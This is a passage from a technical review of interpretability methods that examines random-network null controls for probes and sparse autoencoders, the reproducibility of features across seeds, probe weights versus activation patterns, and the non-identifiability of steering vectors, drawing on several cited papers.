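With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. With 20 networks, a single random network that ties with the trained one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095.

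In a version of the experiment with 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks, sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers differed significantly. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since 20 networks give only a coarse test and its advantage over them grew in the later layers.

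A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained token embeddings, which are the network's input vectors, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers their lead was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. This lead measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, the lead would have included all the information the trained embeddings contain.

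The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null. This suits methods that depend on individual coordinates, but it makes the test useless for linear probes with the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. Every probe on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated ones with the same readouts and the same penalty, so every rotated copy would tie with the original and p would be 1 whatever the network had learned.

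### Information that survives random layers

When a probe succeeds on a random network, the information may really be there. A random layer that multiplied its input by an invertible matrix would only change the coordinates, so a probe adjusted to match would give the same readouts as before. Real layers aren't purely linear, but they can preserve much of their input.

A probe's good fit does not establish that the network learned the property or uses it. If the probe does equally well on random networks, its accuracy is no evidence of learning. Better performance on the trained network shows that training made the property easier to decode, but later layers may still not use it. Experiments that change activations test more directly whether the network uses the property, but they also need null controls because sufficiently flexible alignment maps can succeed even on random networks.

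### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers can also use random networks to check interpretability scores like those in the previous section, which test how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed such scores for SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several variants:

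- a model with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the original model before its first training step;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that "cat" never had the same vector twice.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three kinds of random network overlapped, while the variant with fresh vectors scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

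Fresh vectors score near chance, so the measure does detect something, namely features that respond consistently to the text. Random networks also have such features. If an input is a sparse sum Dz, a random linear layer W turns it into (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z and a new dictionary WD. An SAE can then find real features of the text that the network did not learn through training. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random non-linear layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

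To look for a difference not reflected in the scores, they measured the entropy of each feature's activity, meaning how widely it was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones, so the random networks' features mostly detected one or a few particular tokens.

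This is a useful warning sign for features that only detect tokens, but entropy doesn't measure abstraction, since it was consistently high for the variant with fresh vectors, whose features had no recognisable meaning. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't show that SAEs on trained models find more than SAEs on random ones, not that they find nothing more.

### Why random features are easy to read

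*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a general argument for why probes can succeed on random networks. Let z be a variable that helps determine the input, such as the position of an object in a picture. Suppose z is the average of infinitely many random features ψ of the input, each multiplied by a suitable weight β. A network with d random features contains a sample of d of these features. A linear probe that multiplies each feature by β/d and adds the results therefore estimates z, just as a poll estimates a population average.

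The expected squared error of this estimate is at most K²c²/d, where K is the largest size a feature can have and c measures how hard it is to build z from such features. The error shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, without any training. For two variables with K = c = 1, 2,000 random features are enough to keep the total squared error at or below 0.01 with a probability of at least 90%. If c is 2, the same guarantee requires 8,000 features. For a complicated concept, c could be very large, so the theorem doesn't imply that everything is easy to read from a random network of ordinary size.

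A linear probe can therefore succeed on two very different kinds of network. In the first, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the activations are a linear function of the variables plus a comparatively small remainder. In the second, the probe can recover the variables, but they account for little of the variation in the activations.

### Predicting the activations from the variables

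To tell these apart, they reverse the probe and predict the activations f(x) from the variables z(x):

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Here E is an average over inputs, and W and μ are the matrix and constant that predict best. Suppose an activation vector has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. Two are the variables themselves, and the other 98 are unrelated to those variables. An ordinary probe recovers the variables perfectly, so its forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02.

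Two variables can explain at most as much of the activations' variance as the top two principal components do. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a share of this maximum, which makes networks easier to compare.

They add two other tests, spectral concentration and transfer. The spectral concentration test takes as many leading principal components as there are variables, rescales them to equal variance, and measures the average share of each component that is linear in the variables. The transfer test trains a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and applies it under another.

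A simulation with known answers drew two variables at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to small ReLU networks. The networks either had random weights or were trained to output the two variables. By a width of about 100, forward R² was close to 1 for both kinds. Reverse R² was about 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but levelled off near 0.2 for random ones.

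The theory predicts that the random networks' reverse R² will approach zero, and Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the plateau to the networks' limited width. But the variables already explained 24.5% of the variance of the 256 cosines, so the random networks may have passed on most of what they received.

The other two tests distinguished trained networks from random ones less well when the networks were wide. At a width of 1,024, spectral concentration had risen to 0.71 for random networks, compared with about 1 for trained ones, and random networks did nearly as well on transfer.

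Networks trained without the penalty had a forward R² of 1.000 but a reverse R² of 0.78. The penalty discourages the large weights needed to read a variable with little variance in the activations. This affects reverse R², which depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If an activation consists of z and one unrelated coordinate, both with variance 1, reverse R² is 0.5. Multiplying z's coordinate by 10 raises reverse R² to 100/101, or about 0.99. Reverse R² can therefore differ between networks with identical outputs, as can the cosines between embeddings.

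### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, with four people and two animals per scene, and tested how well image models represent the 12 position coordinates. Each cell lists the trained network's result first and the random-weight network's second. The last column is the correlation between the true positions and the predictions of a probe trained on the other style.

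| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

ResNet-50 has an older design than DINOv3 and CLIP, which are transformers. Decoding worked slightly better from the random ResNet-50 than from the trained one, so a forward R² of 0.93 is no evidence of learning for this model. Kutluozen and colleagues exclude ResNet-50 from their overall counts because its random version used uncalibrated normalisation settings.

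Training increased both forward and reverse R² in all six transformers tested. In DINOv3-B/16, forward R² rose by a factor of 1.4 and reverse R² by a factor of eight. Still, the 12 positions account for only 26% to 38% of the attainable variance in the transformers' summary vectors, so these vectors are far from a linear world model. Larger DINOv3 models had higher forward but lower reverse R², so reverse R² shouldn't be read as a measure of model quality.

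Probes on random networks also need to be fitted as carefully as probes on trained ones. In a first analysis with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, forward R² was 0.88 for trained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.33 for the random version. Random features have much less variance, so the same penalty constrained their probe more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation reduced the gap in R² from 0.55 to 0.25.

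The transfer results are weaker than the paper's description of them. The paper calls the contribution of training style-invariant because, with activations averaged over all parts of the image, the gap between trained and random DINOv3 was 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles. But the trained network's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For CLIP, training made almost no difference to transfer.

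On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, trained networks again came closer to their ceilings, reaching 28% to 36%, compared with 7% to 11% for random ones. On simple computer-drawn images, random networks sometimes scored higher. For a benchmark of single coloured shapes, reverse R² was 0.11 for trained DINOv3 and 0.67 for the random version. Raw pixels gave 0.84, because position, size and colour explain most of what changes in such pictures. A random network that stays close to its input will therefore score well without having learned anything. Changing how the variables were encoded as numbers also changed whether the trained or the random network scored higher in two of six combinations of transformer and benchmark.

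Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen variables. A network with low scores may still represent a variable along a curve, or along a direction that has little variance but that later layers depend on.

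## Repeating the fit with new seeds and new samples

A null control changes the network or the labels. A researcher can also keep both the same and repeat the fit with a new random seed, which sets the fitted model's starting weights, or with a new sample of inputs. If the fitted values differ a lot between runs, we can't rely on those from any single run.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence because refitting measures only an estimate's variance, not its bias. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the earlier example with two nearly equal activations, the penalised probe's weight on h1 had a variance of 0.01 and a squared bias of 0.88, so repeated fits would reveal only about 1% of the average squared error.

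The effect of changing the seed depends on the method. For a given dataset, a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so every seed leads to the same probe if training runs long enough. Measuring how much its weights vary therefore requires new samples. SAE training has many local optima, so a new seed alone can produce a different dictionary.

### Weights and activation patterns

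Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 = s + n and h2 = n, where s is the signal a researcher wants to read and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) returns h1 − h2, which equals s. Its weights on h1 and h2 have the same magnitude, although h2 contains none of the signal and only serves to cancel the noise.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discussed this problem in brain research. They give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. A map of probe weights could point the surgeon to a place that records only noise. The alternative they proposed is the activation pattern, Cov(h)·w divided by the variance of the readout. Each entry of Cov(h)·w is the covariance between one activation and the readout. If s and n are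 independent and both have variance 1, the calculation is

```
covariance of (h1, h2):     | 2   1 |
                            | 1   1 |

times the weights (1, −1):  ( 2 − 1,  1 − 1 )  =  ( 1, 0 )
```

The readout is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0) and correctly shows no signal in h2.

Weights can also mislead by being zero where the signal is present. If h1 = s and h2 = s + n, the best weights are (1, 0), although the pattern, (1, 1), shows the signal in both h1 and h2.

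A probe's weights extract a signal from the activations, while the pattern is how the activations change with that signal. The difference matters when using a probe for steering. In the first example, adding the pattern (1, 0) to the activations raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding the weights (1, −1) raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1.

Patterns also depend on the data. If s and n were correlated in the researcher's sample, the pattern would have a nonzero entry for h2. In the earlier case, where harmful requests are always longer, the pattern from every refit would include activations that vary with length.

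### Stable patterns and less stable weights

Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the stability of weights and patterns in their probes on written reasoning. They trained each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and took the least similar pair of the five versions. For the weights, the median cosine of this pair was 0.82 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is an angle of roughly 35 degrees. For the patterns, it was 0.99 on both models. The probes' scores hardly varied between folds, so versions with noticeably different weights predicted about equally well.

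The median cosine between a probe's weights and its own pattern was also low, at 0.30 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen. The pattern was nearly identical to the difference between the two classes' average activations, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built their steering directions from averages.

These cosines probably understate how much the weights would vary between independent samples, because any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions. The patterns' score of 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because multiplying by the covariance matrix amplifies the directions in which activations vary most and shrinks the others, where fits tend to disagree. In the example of two nearly equal activations, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but their patterns are nearly identical, at (2, 2) and (2, 2.01). The patterns reliably show that both activations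 vary with the property, but they can't show which one the correct probe would use.

How much weights and patterns differ also depends on the coordinates. In whitened coordinates, the covariance matrix is the identity, so weights and patterns are the same vector and equally stable.

### Concept vectors and sample size

A concept activation vector is a direction that separates activations for examples of a concept, such as striped images, from activations for random examples. It is usually the weight vector of a linear probe. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) studied how much the vector changes when the concept examples stay fixed and each run draws N new random examples. The paper measured variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates.

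They prove that, for large N, this variability falls in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random examples reduce the variance by a factor of ten and the typical deviation by a factor of about three. The proof for logistic regression assumes that the vector approaches a fixed limit as N grows. For a vector computed as the difference between two averages, the result follows because the average of the concept examples doesn't change, and the variance of an average of N independent samples is the variance of one sample divided by N.

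In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, they fitted curves of the form a/N + b. These are the results for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50:

| Method | a | b | a/N at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.0999 | 0.026 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.010 |
| Difference of averages | 7.24 | 0.0106 | 0.024 |

The number b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random examples if the curve continued to hold. For the hinge-loss classifier, b makes up 98% of the fitted variance at N = 300, so more examples would hardly reduce the variance.

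The theory predicts a floor of zero. One explanation for a higher fitted value is randomness in training, since software often fits hinge-loss classifiers by processing the examples in random order. Another is that the variance doesn't follow 1/N exactly at these sample sizes, so the fitted curve levels off too early. The difference of averages involves no randomness in training and shouldn't have a floor, but its fitted floor, b, was 0.0106 here and reached 0.209 on a dataset for predicting income. So a positive b doesn't prove that some variance is irreducible. Refitting on the same examples with different seeds would show how much of the variance comes from training.

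Even with a floor of zero, the vector could still be wrong, because every run uses the same concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a widely used image collection has about 50 examples per concept. If most of the striped examples were animals, every run would include "animal" in the direction for "striped".

Researchers often use these vectors to compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the model's score for that class. The TCAV score for stripes and zebras might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. In most of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling even as the vectors became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline images, for which the step has almost no effect. If the effect is exactly zero for the limiting vector, it is about equally likely to be positive or negative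 in each run, however large N is.

They recommend averaging the score over several runs, which divides its variance by the number of runs. This makes the score repeatable, but splitting a fixed budget across runs leaves fewer examples for each. The average then approaches the typical score for vectors fitted to small samples, which may differ from the score for the vector that the fit would converge to with unlimited data.

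### Data with no best finite weights

A further problem with unpenalized logistic regression is that no finite weights minimize the loss when the classes are perfectly separable. Suppose a probe with one weight w has to separate an activation of 1, labelled positive, from an activation of −1, labelled negative. The loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight is best. The same happens whenever some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, because scaling those weights up lowers the loss on every example.

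In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet-50, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't for each probe. The two sets of images were perfectly separable for all 148 objects. When there are far more activations than images, a probe can usually separate even randomly labelled images, so perfect separation isn't evidence that the network represents the objects.

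They therefore ignored the length of the weight vector and kept only its direction. But the direction depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, while Adam, an algorithm that adapts its step sizes, gave substantially different weights. A researcher who repeats the fit with the same algorithm won't see this difference. A penalty on squared weights restores a single finite solution, which depends on the strength of the penalty.

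Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also looked for a bias that refits could share. For each object, such as a horse, they collected 50 images that the standard probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object. The second probes had no examples of their objects in training, but they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting them, compared with 81% for the standard probes. They conclude that standard probes rely heavily on things that tend to appear alongside the object. If so, probes refitted on new samples from the same image collection would share this reliance and agree with each other.

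The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The misclassified images all had high readouts on the first probe, so the second probe would learn a similar direction even if the first probe detected horses with some random error. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any examples of the concept, so accuracy alone is poor evidence of what a probe detects.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

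Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Features have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the dictionary vectors and once with the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

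Only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M. These matches aren't due to chance, because in Pythia's 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unshared features slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and a curve with a nonzero floor fitted the decline much better than one that fell to zero. Some of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE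 had a cosine of 0.10 with it and a quite different description.

In the largest experiment of this kind, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

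Repeating the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, as a null control, produced few stable features, although automated descriptions of the features could still score highly. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one when description scores could have been misleading.

### Why the rates differ

Two smaller studies used Pythia-70M. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of k, the number of active features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also compared TopK SAEs across three seeds. Together with the earlier results, the reported rates range from under 2% to 75%:

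| Study | Model | SAE features | What counts as a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Dictionary and encoder, one other run | 30% |
| | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Dictionary and encoder, one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Dictionary only, average over 95 other runs | 75% |
| | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Dictionary only, at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
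| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | Dictionary only, both other runs | 64% |
| | Pythia-70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | Dictionary only, both other runs | 3% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, k = 40 to 320 | 16,384 | Dictionary and encoder, three runs | under 2% |

The matching rule alone can greatly change the share of features that count as matched. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's tests, on SAEs trained directly on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a match when only the dictionary vectors were compared, but only 1.7% did when the encoder weights also had to match. Requiring one-to-one pairs seems to matter much less. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several features to match the same one, and the set of matched features hardly changed when they switched to one-to-one pairs.

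A threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose. The "jazz music" vector from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.71 with both "music" and "jazz", so it could count as a match for either, even though those two are perpendicular. Lim and colleagues checked real matches for this problem by comparing the features' activations. For stable features, the activation strengths of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Most of the matches they counted therefore behave like the same feature.

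Training choices also affect reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK SAEs were less reproducible at larger values of k, plausibly because more active features allow more ways to write the same activation. At k = 256, many of Lim and colleagues' features were almost never active, and only about 16% of the others were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that training for longer, on up to 10 billion tokens, reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which may partly explain the low figure for Llama, although that model was also larger.

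The share of stable features also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, a standard SAE with a penalty on total strength had 81% stable features and explained 83% of the variance. A TopK SAE with a similar number of active features had 52% stable features and explained 89% of the variance. Reproducibility seems to trade off against fit, but JumpReLU avoided some of this trade-off. It had 60% stable features when it explained 90% of the variance, compared with 50% for TopK at the same level of fit.

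More reproducible SAEs aren't necessarily more accurate. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, JumpReLU recovered far fewer of the planted features than TopK did. The standard SAE's penalty can also bias every run in the same way, as in the earlier case where it always selected d1 and d3 although the data came from d1 and d2.

All of these rates may be higher than they would be with new data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every seed on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes features easier to match. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched.

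### Changing the size of the dictionary

Repeating a fit with the same settings doesn't show how much the result depends on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying the number of features from 768 to 98,304.

They then inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which meant they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented that information and was now adding it twice. An example of the first kind is a feature for the phrase "make sure" in the SAE with 1,536 features. The closest features in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text where that feature was active.

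Larger SAEs can also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Its codes are sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. In a test with five options, a language model used descriptions of the parts to pick the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

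This shows that many features can be split into meaningful parts, but not that the network uses those parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and its own decomposition may not be unique. A dictionary also changes only partly with size, since most directions in one of Peng and colleagues' SAEs recurred in all the larger ones. But even a perfectly reproducible dictionary could be useless to a researcher who needs a single feature for "blue" if the dictionary is the wrong size.

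### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed the information or divided it up differently. For example, one run might learn two features in a plane, at angles of 0 and 120 degrees, while another learns two in the same plane at 60 and 180 degrees. No cosine between the runs is above 0.5, so no feature has a match. But both pairs span the same plane, so the plane is reproducible even though the directions within it are not. Similarly, the data in the first example determined w1 + w2 but not w1.

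Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 features in general directions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, too, the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as for that SAE's own. But this subspace is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the vectors use substantially, was 59% to 65% of the activation space's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. Some of that difference may arise because there are fewer unstable features. Agreement on a subspace this large is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane, and Gerasimov and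 colleagues say they haven't shown that all instability arises in this way.

Unstable features also matter less individually. Removing them worsened reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. It is therefore safer to draw a conclusion about how much of the reconstruction depends on features that recur often across runs than about one feature from one run.

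Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a more extreme case in small networks trained to solve physics equations. Only 1% to 2% of features matched across SAE seeds, and the average cosine between paired features was about 0.35, compared with about 0.27 for the closest of 512 random vectors. They also measured how small a region of the solution changed when they removed a feature, and say this was stable across separately trained networks, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations. However, the table they cite has spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical concepts, so the evidence for this stability is unclear.

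### Making the fits more reproducible

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE changes the conditions on the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of matching features from under 2% to about 35% among features still in use. But at k = 40, it reduced the number of features in use from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of matching features rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

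They also report that the penalty doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs first. Lim and colleagues wanted to find stable features with less compute, and predicted them from six statistics of a single run. Their classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active. The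 most useful statistic was how close a feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. To their surprise, features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones.

Selecting features because they recur almost guarantees a more reproducible dictionary, but it also keeps any wrong feature that every run learns. If all the pooled SAEs had a strength penalty and learned "jazz music" instead of "jazz", the pooled dictionary would also contain "jazz music", with a reappearance rate close to 100%.

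## Experiments that change activations

Probes, SAEs and their controls work from recorded activations. Researchers can also change the activations and observe the output, as in the example with two redundant units, where setting A to 1 ruled out one of the wrong circuits. In language models, though, they usually have to fit the intervention too, learning which vector to add or which part of the activations to swap, and several interventions can fit equally well.

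### Steering vectors with the same effect

Let v be a steering vector, α the strength with which researchers add it at one layer, and J the matrix of how much each output logit changes per unit change in each activation. For small α,

logits after steering ≈ logits before steering + α·Jv.

Let J be the Jacobian of the later layers, and suppose that Jn = 0 for some vector n. Then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding v + n to the activations has the same first-order effect on the output as adding the steering vector v. The same holds for v plus any multiple of n. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes that a model's outputs can't identify a steering vector.

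For example, if J is (1, 1), the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all raise a logit by 2. They differ only by multiples of (1, −1), which has no effect on the logit.

But J changes with the prompt. If it is (1, 0) on a second prompt, the same three vectors raise the logit by 2, 1 and 0, and the two prompts together determine both entries of v. The argument therefore holds only if the later layers ignore the same vector on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the ignored directions are the same across prompts, but they don't measure J on any prompt.

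Some models do have such a direction. In GPT-2, every component that reads the activations first subtracts the average of their coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate never changes the output. The Llama and Qwen models in the paper's experiments don't subtract the average.

### Tests on Llama and Qwen

The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at their middle layers towards five traits, including formality and positive sentiment. For each trait, they computed the steering vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used classifiers to score the steered models' text. They then compared the effects of steering with v and with v + u, where u is a random vector perpendicular to v. They measured the difference using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

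With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. With 100 texts per condition, chance alone would give about 0.11, so u had no detectable effect on the scores. In another experiment, d came close to 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to more variable classifier scores, but d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should lower d.

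The small values of d don't show that u lies in the null space, the set of vectors that the later layers ignore. A vector in the null space would leave the logits unchanged. The paper also reports how far the logits moved, this time with u as long as v:

| Trait | Qwen: steering with v | Qwen: adding u to v | Llama: steering with v | Llama: adding u to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
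| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

On Qwen, adding u moved the logits about as far as v itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding u moved the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. The shift from adding u was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large on Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 times as large on Llama. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v moves the activations about √2 times as far as adding u does. If the logits responded equally to changes in every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is within the range measured on Qwen.

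A simpler explanation for the unchanged trait scores is that each score is a single number. To first order, adding v to the activations changes a score by g·v, where g is the score's gradient. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with g, so adding it hardly changes that score, even if it changes much else about the output. A researcher still can't identify v from the score, because one number puts only one constraint on v's 4,096 coordinates. But this non-identifiability is weaker than the kind in the null-space argument, since a researcher could distinguish many of these vectors by measuring other outputs.

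The paper also compares v with a second steering vector, v2, which is the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across the ten combinations of trait and model, yet d was never above about 0.25. The cosine was lowest for sentiment on Llama, where the vectors were 123 degrees apart and d was 0.19.

Two vectors that barely steer the model would also give a small d. For example, if v raised sentiment by 0.10 standard deviations and v2 lowered it by 0.09, d would be only 0.19 even though the effects were opposite. The paper reports that steering works and plots scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but it gives no figures for how far v moved each trait from its unsteered level.

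The effects may have been small. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the software could just as well have returned −v2. If v and v2 both raised every trait strongly, the software must have returned the sign that raises the trait all ten times, unless the researchers chose the signs by their effects, which the paper doesn't mention.

Finally, the paper estimates the size of the null space by counting the directions in which activations barely vary across 200 prompts. Two hundred activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would count as null regardless of what the later layers did. The later layers may also respond strongly to a direction in which ordinary activations barely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

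### Matching any algorithm to any network

Unlike steering tests, tests of alignment maps require a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses to compute its output. The map gives a layer new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps the values of those coordinates, then transforms the result back to the layer's original coordinates. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if it can be any invertible function.

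They proved that a map with perfect IIA then exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
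- The network solves the task.

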